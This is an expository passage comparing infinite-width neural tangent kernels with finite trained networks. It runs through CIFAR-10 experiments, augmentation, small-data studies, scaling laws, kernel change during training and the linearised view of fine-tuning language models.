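For a fully connected network, the infinite-width kernel depends only on the lengths of two inputs and the angle between them, so shuffling the pixels of every image in the same way would not change the kernel. The kernel of a convolutional network does depend on the arrangement of the pixels, because it compares patches of the two images. In *On Exact Computation with an Infinitely Wide Neural Net* (2019), Arora and colleagues gave an exact algorithm for computing this convolutional kernel and proved that wide networks and kernel regression are equivalent at a given test point.

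For two CIFAR-10 images, the algorithm keeps a table with one entry for every pair of pixel positions, about a million in all, and updates it layer by layer. If the network has no pooling, the last step adds up the entries for matching positions. Global average pooling averages each channel over the whole image before the output layer, so the last step averages all the entries instead.

Arora and colleagues compared these kernels with networks of 1,024 channels per layer on the full CIFAR-10 dataset. They trained the networks with stochastic gradient descent on the squared loss, without augmentation (adding altered copies of the images), weight decay or batch normalisation (rescaling activations within each batch). They tried three learning rates and reported the best average accuracy over three runs. The table gives test accuracy in per cent.

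| Layers | Network, no pooling | Kernel, no pooling | Network, pooling | Kernel, pooling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 60.0 | 64.5 | 63.8 | 70.5 |
| 4 | 60.2 | 65.5 | 80.9 | 75.9 |
| 6 | 64.1 | 66.0 | 83.8 | 76.7 |
| 11 | 69.5 | 65.9 | 82.9 | 77.4 |
| 21 | 75.6 | 64.1 | 83.3 | 77.1 |

The best kernel reached 77.4%, about 10 points above any earlier fixed kernel and 5.5 points below the network of the same depth. Arora and colleagues concluded that finite width has benefits and that theory confined to the kernel regime probably can't fully explain the success of neural networks.

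The results also depend strongly on depth. The kernel was more accurate than the network at up to six layers without pooling, but only at three layers with pooling. At 21 layers without pooling, the network led by more than 11 points, because extra depth helped the network but not the kernel. The three-layer network without pooling never reached full training accuracy, so its low score partly reflects incomplete training. *Approximation and Learning with Deep Convolutional Models* (2021) also reports a kernel that did better, with 87.9% accuracy against about 83% for the best finite network. It suggests that depth may be what lets trained networks adapt to the structure of a problem.

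A fair comparison requires the exact infinite-width kernel, because a finite network's kernel at the start of training is a poor substitute. Arora and colleagues also built approximate kernels from the gradients of randomly initialised networks with 128 channels. Even for the simple task of telling airplanes from cars, using these instead of the exact kernel could reduce accuracy by 5 points.

### Building image symmetries into the kernel

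Augmentation adds little computation when training a network, which can train on a new version of each image in every pass. It adds much more for a kernel method, because each new version counts as another example and the size of the kernel matrix grows with the square of the number of examples. *Enhanced Convolutional Neural Tangent Kernels* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2019) includes some augmentation in the kernel itself.

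Take a group of transformations g, such as all shifts of an image, and suppose that transforming both inputs in the same way leaves the kernel k unchanged. Define a new kernel by averaging over the group:

k_G(x, x′) = average over g of k(g(x), x′).

Li and colleagues proved that regression with k_G on the original images gives the same predictions as regression with k on all the transformed copies. By symmetry, every copy of an image gets the same coefficient, so the regression has only one unknown per original image.

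Global average pooling applies this average to all shifts, and pixels that leave one side of the image re-enter on the other. It is equivalent to training on 1,024 shifted copies of every CIFAR-10 image, or about 51 million images. But large shifts cut objects in half, so Li and colleagues averaged over shifts of at most c pixels in each direction. With eight convolutional layers, the tangent kernel's accuracy was 66.3% with no pooling, 79.7% at c = 16 and 77.4% with global pooling. Adding mirror images raised the best result to 81.4%. On Fashion-MNIST, where the clothes are already centred, the best c was 4.

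A kernel method reached 88.9% accuracy, about the same as the early convolutional network AlexNet, on images first passed through filters made from 2,048 random patches of the training images. Its kernel was that of an infinitely wide network in which only the last layer learns. The tangent kernel, for which all layers learn, reached 88.4%. The filters adapt the kernel to the training images, though not to their labels, so these figures measure how well a kernel method can perform but do not test the theory of randomly initialised networks.

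### Small datasets

Kernels are most practical on small datasets. *Harnessing the Power of Infinitely Wide Deep Nets on Small-data Tasks* (Arora, Salakhutdinov and colleagues, 2019) compared classifiers on 90 datasets from the UCI repository, a standard collection of mostly small, tabular problems. The datasets had 10 to 5,000 examples, with a median of 583. The networks had one to five layers of 512 neurons.

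| Classifier | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Tangent kernel | 81.95% |
| Random forest | 81.56% |
| Gaussian kernel | 81.03% |
| Network, scaling used in the kernel theory | 81.02% |
| Network, standard random start | 80.88% |

The kernel beat the networks by only about one point on average, and on every dataset the kernel and the network with the matching scaling were within 5 points of each other. Arora and colleagues suggest that the kernel did slightly better because its predictions don't depend on a random initialisation. *Random Features for the Neural Tangent Kernel* (2021) also reports that the tangent kernel did best across 90 small UCI datasets.

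The close agreement suggests that the kernel describes networks well when data are scarce. However, the study used the kernel in a support vector machine, which separates classes by a wide margin, and no theorem showed that this is equivalent to training a wide network. Arora and colleagues also tuned how many of the lower layers to treat as frozen. The one-point difference therefore reflects both infinite width and a different fitting method.

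A second experiment compared convolutional kernels with ResNet-34, a 34-layer residual network, on between 10 and 1,280 CIFAR-10 training images, with 20 random samples of each size. With 320 images, a 14-layer kernel reached 36.6% accuracy and the ResNet 33.2%. With 1,280 images, the ResNet was slightly ahead, at 49.1% to 48.9%. The experiment shows which model is more accurate at each sample size, but it can't isolate the effect of width because the architectures also differ.

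### Training choices that change the gap

In *Finite Versus Infinite Neural Networks*, Lee, Schoenholz and colleagues (2020) varied the training method to find out what causes the difference. They used three ReLU architectures on CIFAR-10: a fully connected network with three layers of 2,048 neurons, and two convolutional networks with eight layers of 512 channels, one with global average pooling and one without. Their basic method used a small constant learning rate, the squared loss and no regularisation, to keep the network as close as possible to its kernel. The table gives test accuracy in per cent for networks with the scaling used in the kernel theory.

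| Method | Fully connected | Convolutional, no pooling | Convolutional, pooling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic network | 46.2 | 60.7 | 80.6 |
| With weight decay | 54.3 | 61.3 | 81.2 |
| With weight decay and early stopping | 54.3 | 75.9 | 81.2 |
| With weight decay, early stopping and a large learning rate | 55.4 | 77.5 | 82.4 |
| The same with augmentation | 69.4 | 85.6 | 86.7 |
| Average of 64 basic networks | 58.1 | 71.3 | 85.2 |
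| Tangent kernel | 58.3 | 66.8 | 77.0 |
| Tangent kernel, whitened images | 59.7 | 69.8 | 83.2 |
| Tangent kernel, whitened images and augmentation | 61.5 | 70.5 | 83.7 |

With the basic method, the kernel was more accurate than the network for the first two architectures and less accurate for the third. Infinite networks therefore do worse only for some architectures, not in general as is commonly assumed.

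#### Randomness from the start

Averaging the predictions of 64 fully connected networks raised their accuracy from 46.2% to 58.1%, almost exactly the kernel's accuracy. Most of the gap between a single network and the kernel therefore came from the random term that the network's starting function adds to its predictions. Subtracting the starting output, which removes part of this randomness, raised a single network's accuracy to 51.7%. With pooling, the averaged networks were 8 points more accurate than the kernel. Randomness can't explain that difference, so these networks learned something that the kernel did not.

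#### Learning rate

With a fixed kernel, training diverges above a critical learning rate, 2 divided by the kernel's largest eigenvalue. A real network can converge at a higher rate if its weights first move to a region where that eigenvalue is smaller. Successful training above the critical rate is therefore strong evidence that the kernel has changed. Lee and colleagues tried rates up to 32 times the critical one. With the scaling in the table, large rates added about 2 points for the fully connected and pooled networks but had little effect on the convolutional network without pooling.

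#### Weight decay

Ordinary weight decay pulls the weights towards zero, whereas the penalty in kernel regression keeps them near their starting values. Even a very wide network can therefore leave the kernel regime if it is trained with weight decay for long enough. In a rough calculation, weight decay of strength μ shrinks the contribution of the starting weights like e^(−μt). In a network of m neurons, the part of a neuron's weights learned from the data is smaller than the starting weights by a factor of about √m, so the two become comparable at a time of about log(√m)/μ. This time is 3.8/μ for 2,048 neurons, and doubling the width adds only 0.35/μ.

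Weight decay with early stopping had the largest effect on the convolutional network without pooling, raising its accuracy by 15 points to well above its kernel's. This architecture treats every position in the image the same way, but its infinite-width kernel does not benefit from this property. Lee and colleagues conjecture that a network can exploit it only far from the kernel regime. Consistent with this, a narrower network with weight decay remained much more accurate on shifted test images than a wide one without it.

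#### Pooling and preprocessing

Pooling improved both networks and kernels, but it also multiplied the ratio of the kernel's largest to smallest eigenvalues by the number of pixels, here 1,024. Lee and colleagues trained the linearisation of the pooled network for more than 10 million steps and still got less than 90% training accuracy and about 70% test accuracy. The ordinary network fitted the training data without this difficulty, so the linearisation describes neither its training speed nor its accuracy.

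Whitening reduces the correlations between pixels and evens out their variation. On the original images, the basic pooled network reached 80.6% and its kernel 77.0%. With a tuned amount of whitening, the network reached 83.8% and the kernel 83.2%. Most of the gap in this architecture therefore depended on how the images were prepared.

#### Augmentation

Augmentation helped the networks much more than the kernels. It raised the fully connected network's accuracy by 14 points, enough to overtake its kernel. Augmentation produced too many images for Lee and colleagues to solve the full kernel problem, so they fitted the kernel separately to between 32 and 50 augmented versions of the training set and averaged the predictions. This gained at most 2 points.

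### Kernels with millions of examples

Adlam, Lee and colleagues (2023) removed this limitation in *Kernel Regression with Infinite-Width Neural Networks on Millions of Examples* by spreading the calculation over many machines. Their largest dataset had 5 million images, and its kernel matrix took up about 100 terabytes. The matrix was too large to invert directly, so they solved the equations with conjugate gradients, an iterative method.

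When fitted to 20 augmented versions of every CIFAR-10 image at once, the fully connected kernel reached 64.1% accuracy and the convolutional kernel without pooling reached 81.3%. The best earlier results for these two types of kernel, which came from fitting the versions separately, were 62.4% and 73.2%. Augmentation had therefore seemed to help networks without pooling more than their kernels in large part because the kernels had not made full use of the extra images. The corresponding networks were still more accurate, at 69.4% and 85.6%.

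The most accurate kernel came from Myrtle, a ten-layer convolutional architecture with pooling. Its 91.2% accuracy was then the highest published for a pure kernel method on CIFAR-10. The finite Myrtle network reached 96.0%, so the kernel made more than twice as many errors. On CIFAR-10.1, a newer test set of the same kind, the kernel reached 79.4% and the network 89.8%.

Other comparisons were closer. On Tiny ImageNet, a dataset of 100,000 small training images in 200 classes, the kernel reached 44.7% accuracy without augmentation, between two finite networks at 43.1% and 45.4%. In predicting the biological activity of molecules, a kernel for graph networks had an average precision of 0.265. Two simple finite graph networks scored 0.202 and 0.227, and the best method known at the time scored 0.301.

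Adlam and colleagues also trained kernels on CIFAR-5m, a set of synthetic images from a generative model of CIFAR-10. The kernels' errors fell as a power of the number of examples over four to five orders of magnitude, and the exponent was larger for more complex architectures. Power-law improvement with more data therefore doesn't require a network to learn features.

### How fast the error falls with more data

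The result of an accuracy comparison can change with the sample size, as the small CIFAR-10 experiment showed. Vyas, Bansal and Nakkiran (2022), in *Limitations of the NTK for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning*, therefore compared the exponents β in the scaling law test error ∝ n^(−β), where n is the sample size. A larger β means that additional data help more.

One experiment compared a Myrtle network, with 64 channels in its first layer, with its infinite-width kernel and with its own tangent kernel at initialisation. The task was to tell dogs from horses in CIFAR-5m. All three models used the same optimiser, and the network was scaled so that all three would become identical at infinite width. Any difference between them therefore came from the network's finite width.

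| Model | Exponent β | Data needed to halve the error |
|---|---|---|
| Trained network | 0.307 | 10 times as much |
| Infinite-width kernel | 0.213 | 26 times as much |
| Network's own kernel at the start | 0.185 | 42 times as much |

The last column follows from the exponents, since halving the error requires 2^(1/β) times as many examples. If these power laws continue, the network's advantage keeps growing with the dataset, so a kernel only slightly less accurate on a small dataset can be much less accurate on a large one.

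The network's exponent stayed between 0.262 and 0.333 when Vyas and colleagues changed the width to 16 or 1,024 channels, raised or lowered the learning rate, removed momentum, used full-batch gradient descent or trained without early stopping. Lowering the learning rate tenfold gave the smallest exponent, and tripling it gave the largest. A moderately small learning rate therefore did not bring the network into the kernel regime.

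Since the network and the kernel must agree at infinite width, a network that does better than its kernel must eventually get worse as it widens. Vyas and colleagues found this with a fixed training set of 4,000 images, where the test error first fell with width, then rose towards the kernel's. The effect was stronger in a five-layer convolutional network trained on 1,000 images of house numbers, which they could widen to 4,096 channels. The initial kernel of the finite network, by contrast, kept improving with width.

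Vyas and colleagues point out that the equivalence theorems apply when the width is much larger than the number of examples, while practical networks usually have far more examples than neurons per layer. This helps explain why their results differ from the earlier measurements on 128 MNIST images, in which wide networks closely followed their linearisations. Their experiments covered only two-class problems, and they don't claim that every dataset or architecture would show the same gap.

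### How much the kernel changes during training

A central condition of the convergence proofs is that the kernel changes little during training, which can be tested by measuring the kernel directly. If it changes a lot, the proofs don't apply, but their conclusion may still be true. In the earlier one-weight model, for example, the kernel can double and gradient descent with small steps still reaches the target.

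To examine the change, Vyas and colleagues trained networks on between 1,000 and 1,024,000 images, calculated each network's tangent kernel at its final weights, and used each kernel as a classifier fitted to 500 images. Kernels from networks trained on more images gave lower test errors. All the kernels were fitted to the same number of images, so the improvement came from the features the networks had learned.

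Vyas and colleagues tested whether a network can be described as a fixed kernel after a short period of feature learning. They took the kernel of a network trained on a fixed number of images and fitted it to larger datasets. The kernel's error still fell more slowly with additional data than that of a network trained on the full dataset.

Researchers disagree about when most of the kernel's change happens. Results from several groups, including Fort and colleagues in 2020, suggested that the kernel changes rapidly at the start of training and more slowly afterwards. Vyas and colleagues took the kernel at many points during training and fitted each one to the full training set. In their settings, the test error of these kernels kept falling at a steady rate through most of training. They present this as a counterexample to the claim that kernels generally stabilise early, not as evidence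 that every network behaves this way.

Several theories of finite-width networks instead let the tangent kernel change but assume that some higher-order version of it stays fixed. Vyas and colleagues found that the higher-order versions also changed considerably during training, so these theories may not be enough to describe practical networks.

The direction of the change matters as well as its size. A common measure of how well a kernel matrix K suits the labels y is the alignment

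yᵀKy / (‖y‖² ‖K‖_F),

where ‖K‖_F is the Frobenius norm. It equals 1 when K is a positive multiple of yyᵀ, so that all of the kernel's variation lies along the labels. For the two inputs 60 degrees apart, it is 0.89 for equal labels and 0.45 for opposite labels. Increasing the alignment for opposite labels would make them faster to learn.

According to Marreddy and Liu, this alignment increased during an initial phase of training in earlier experiments with small starting weights. They also report that Jiang, Cohen and Li (2025), who tracked the individual eigenvectors, found that the eigenvectors' alignment with the target increases during training and that larger learning rates shift this alignment towards the leading eigenvectors. Neither change would occur in the kernel regime, because the eigenvectors would stay fixed.

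Some patterns persist when the kernel changes, such as the power law Marreddy and Liu found between the labels' components and the eigenvalues. A formula based on this power law can therefore be accurate at a given moment even if the kernel is not constant.

### Fine-tuning pretrained language models

The kernel description may fit better when training starts from a pretrained model. The model's features are already useful, so fine-tuning it on a narrower task, often with few examples, may need to move the weights only a little. The relevant kernel then comes from the gradients at the pretrained weights, and pretraining itself need not have been lazy.

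A fixed kernel can work well on features that a network has already learned. In their small-data study, Arora and colleagues took features from a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet and classified them with a convolutional kernel instead of a linear classifier. With eight positive examples per class, the kernel raised the mean average precision from 79.6% to 80.4% on features from the last group of layers, and from 25.3% to 28.5% on features from a middle group.

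In 2022, Malladi and colleagues extended the kernel theory to fine-tuning language models. *Linearization Explains Fine-Tuning in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a meaningful prompt as critical to kernel behaviour in their results. For example, a prompt can turn classifying a film review into predicting a missing word such as "great" or "terrible". The model was already trained to predict words during pretraining, so a suitable prompt reduces how much it has to change.

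Malladi and colleagues also used kernels to analyse low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, a cheaper form of fine-tuning. LoRA keeps a weight matrix W fixed and trains a correction BA, where B has r columns and A has r rows. In the usual version, A starts random and B starts at zero. A short calculation shows how this changes the kernel. For one token and one layer, the gradient with respect to W is the product of a backward signal g and the layer's input h. For two examples, full fine-tuning then gives a kernel of

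(g · g′)(h · h′).

With B = 0, the output does not respond to small changes in A, and the gradient with respect to B gives

(g · g′)(Ah · Ah′).

If the entries of A have variance 1/r, the average of Ah · Ah′ is h · h′, so the two kernels agree on average. For perpendicular inputs of length 1, the two products typically differ by 1/√r, which is 0.35 at rank 8 and 0.125 at rank 64. Summing over many layers can average out some of these differences. Malladi and colleagues proved a bound on the difference between the two kernels, which helps to explain how training a small number of weights can approximate full fine-tuning.

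Work from 2026 applies this description to practical problems. *Linearization Explains Fine-Tuning in Large Language Models* models fine-tuning as kernel regression and uses the kernel's properties to predict how well different fine-tuning choices will perform. *Curvature-Guided LoRA* uses the linear approximation to bring the outputs of LoRA closer to those of full fine-tuning. It notes that theorems justify the approximation for infinitely wide networks with random starting weights, but that the support for pretrained language models is empirical.

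*A Theoretical Framework for LLM Fine-tuning Using Early Stopping for Non-random Initialization* (2026) proves that the kernel remains stable during training from pretrained weights if the network's width and hidden dimension are large enough. The proof applies to networks that include transformer decoders, the architecture of most language models. An earlier result by Sun and Raskutti covered fully connected networks. Like the proofs for random starting weights, the 2026 proof does not establish that a particular model is large enough.

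Individual models therefore still need to be measured. *Where You Backpropagate Matters* (2026) checks for lazy training in LLaMA-3-8B, a language model with 8 billion weights, to support its analysis of fine-tuning through selected token positions. Its theorems assume that the output head, which turns the model's final internal state into predictions, trains in the kernel regime.
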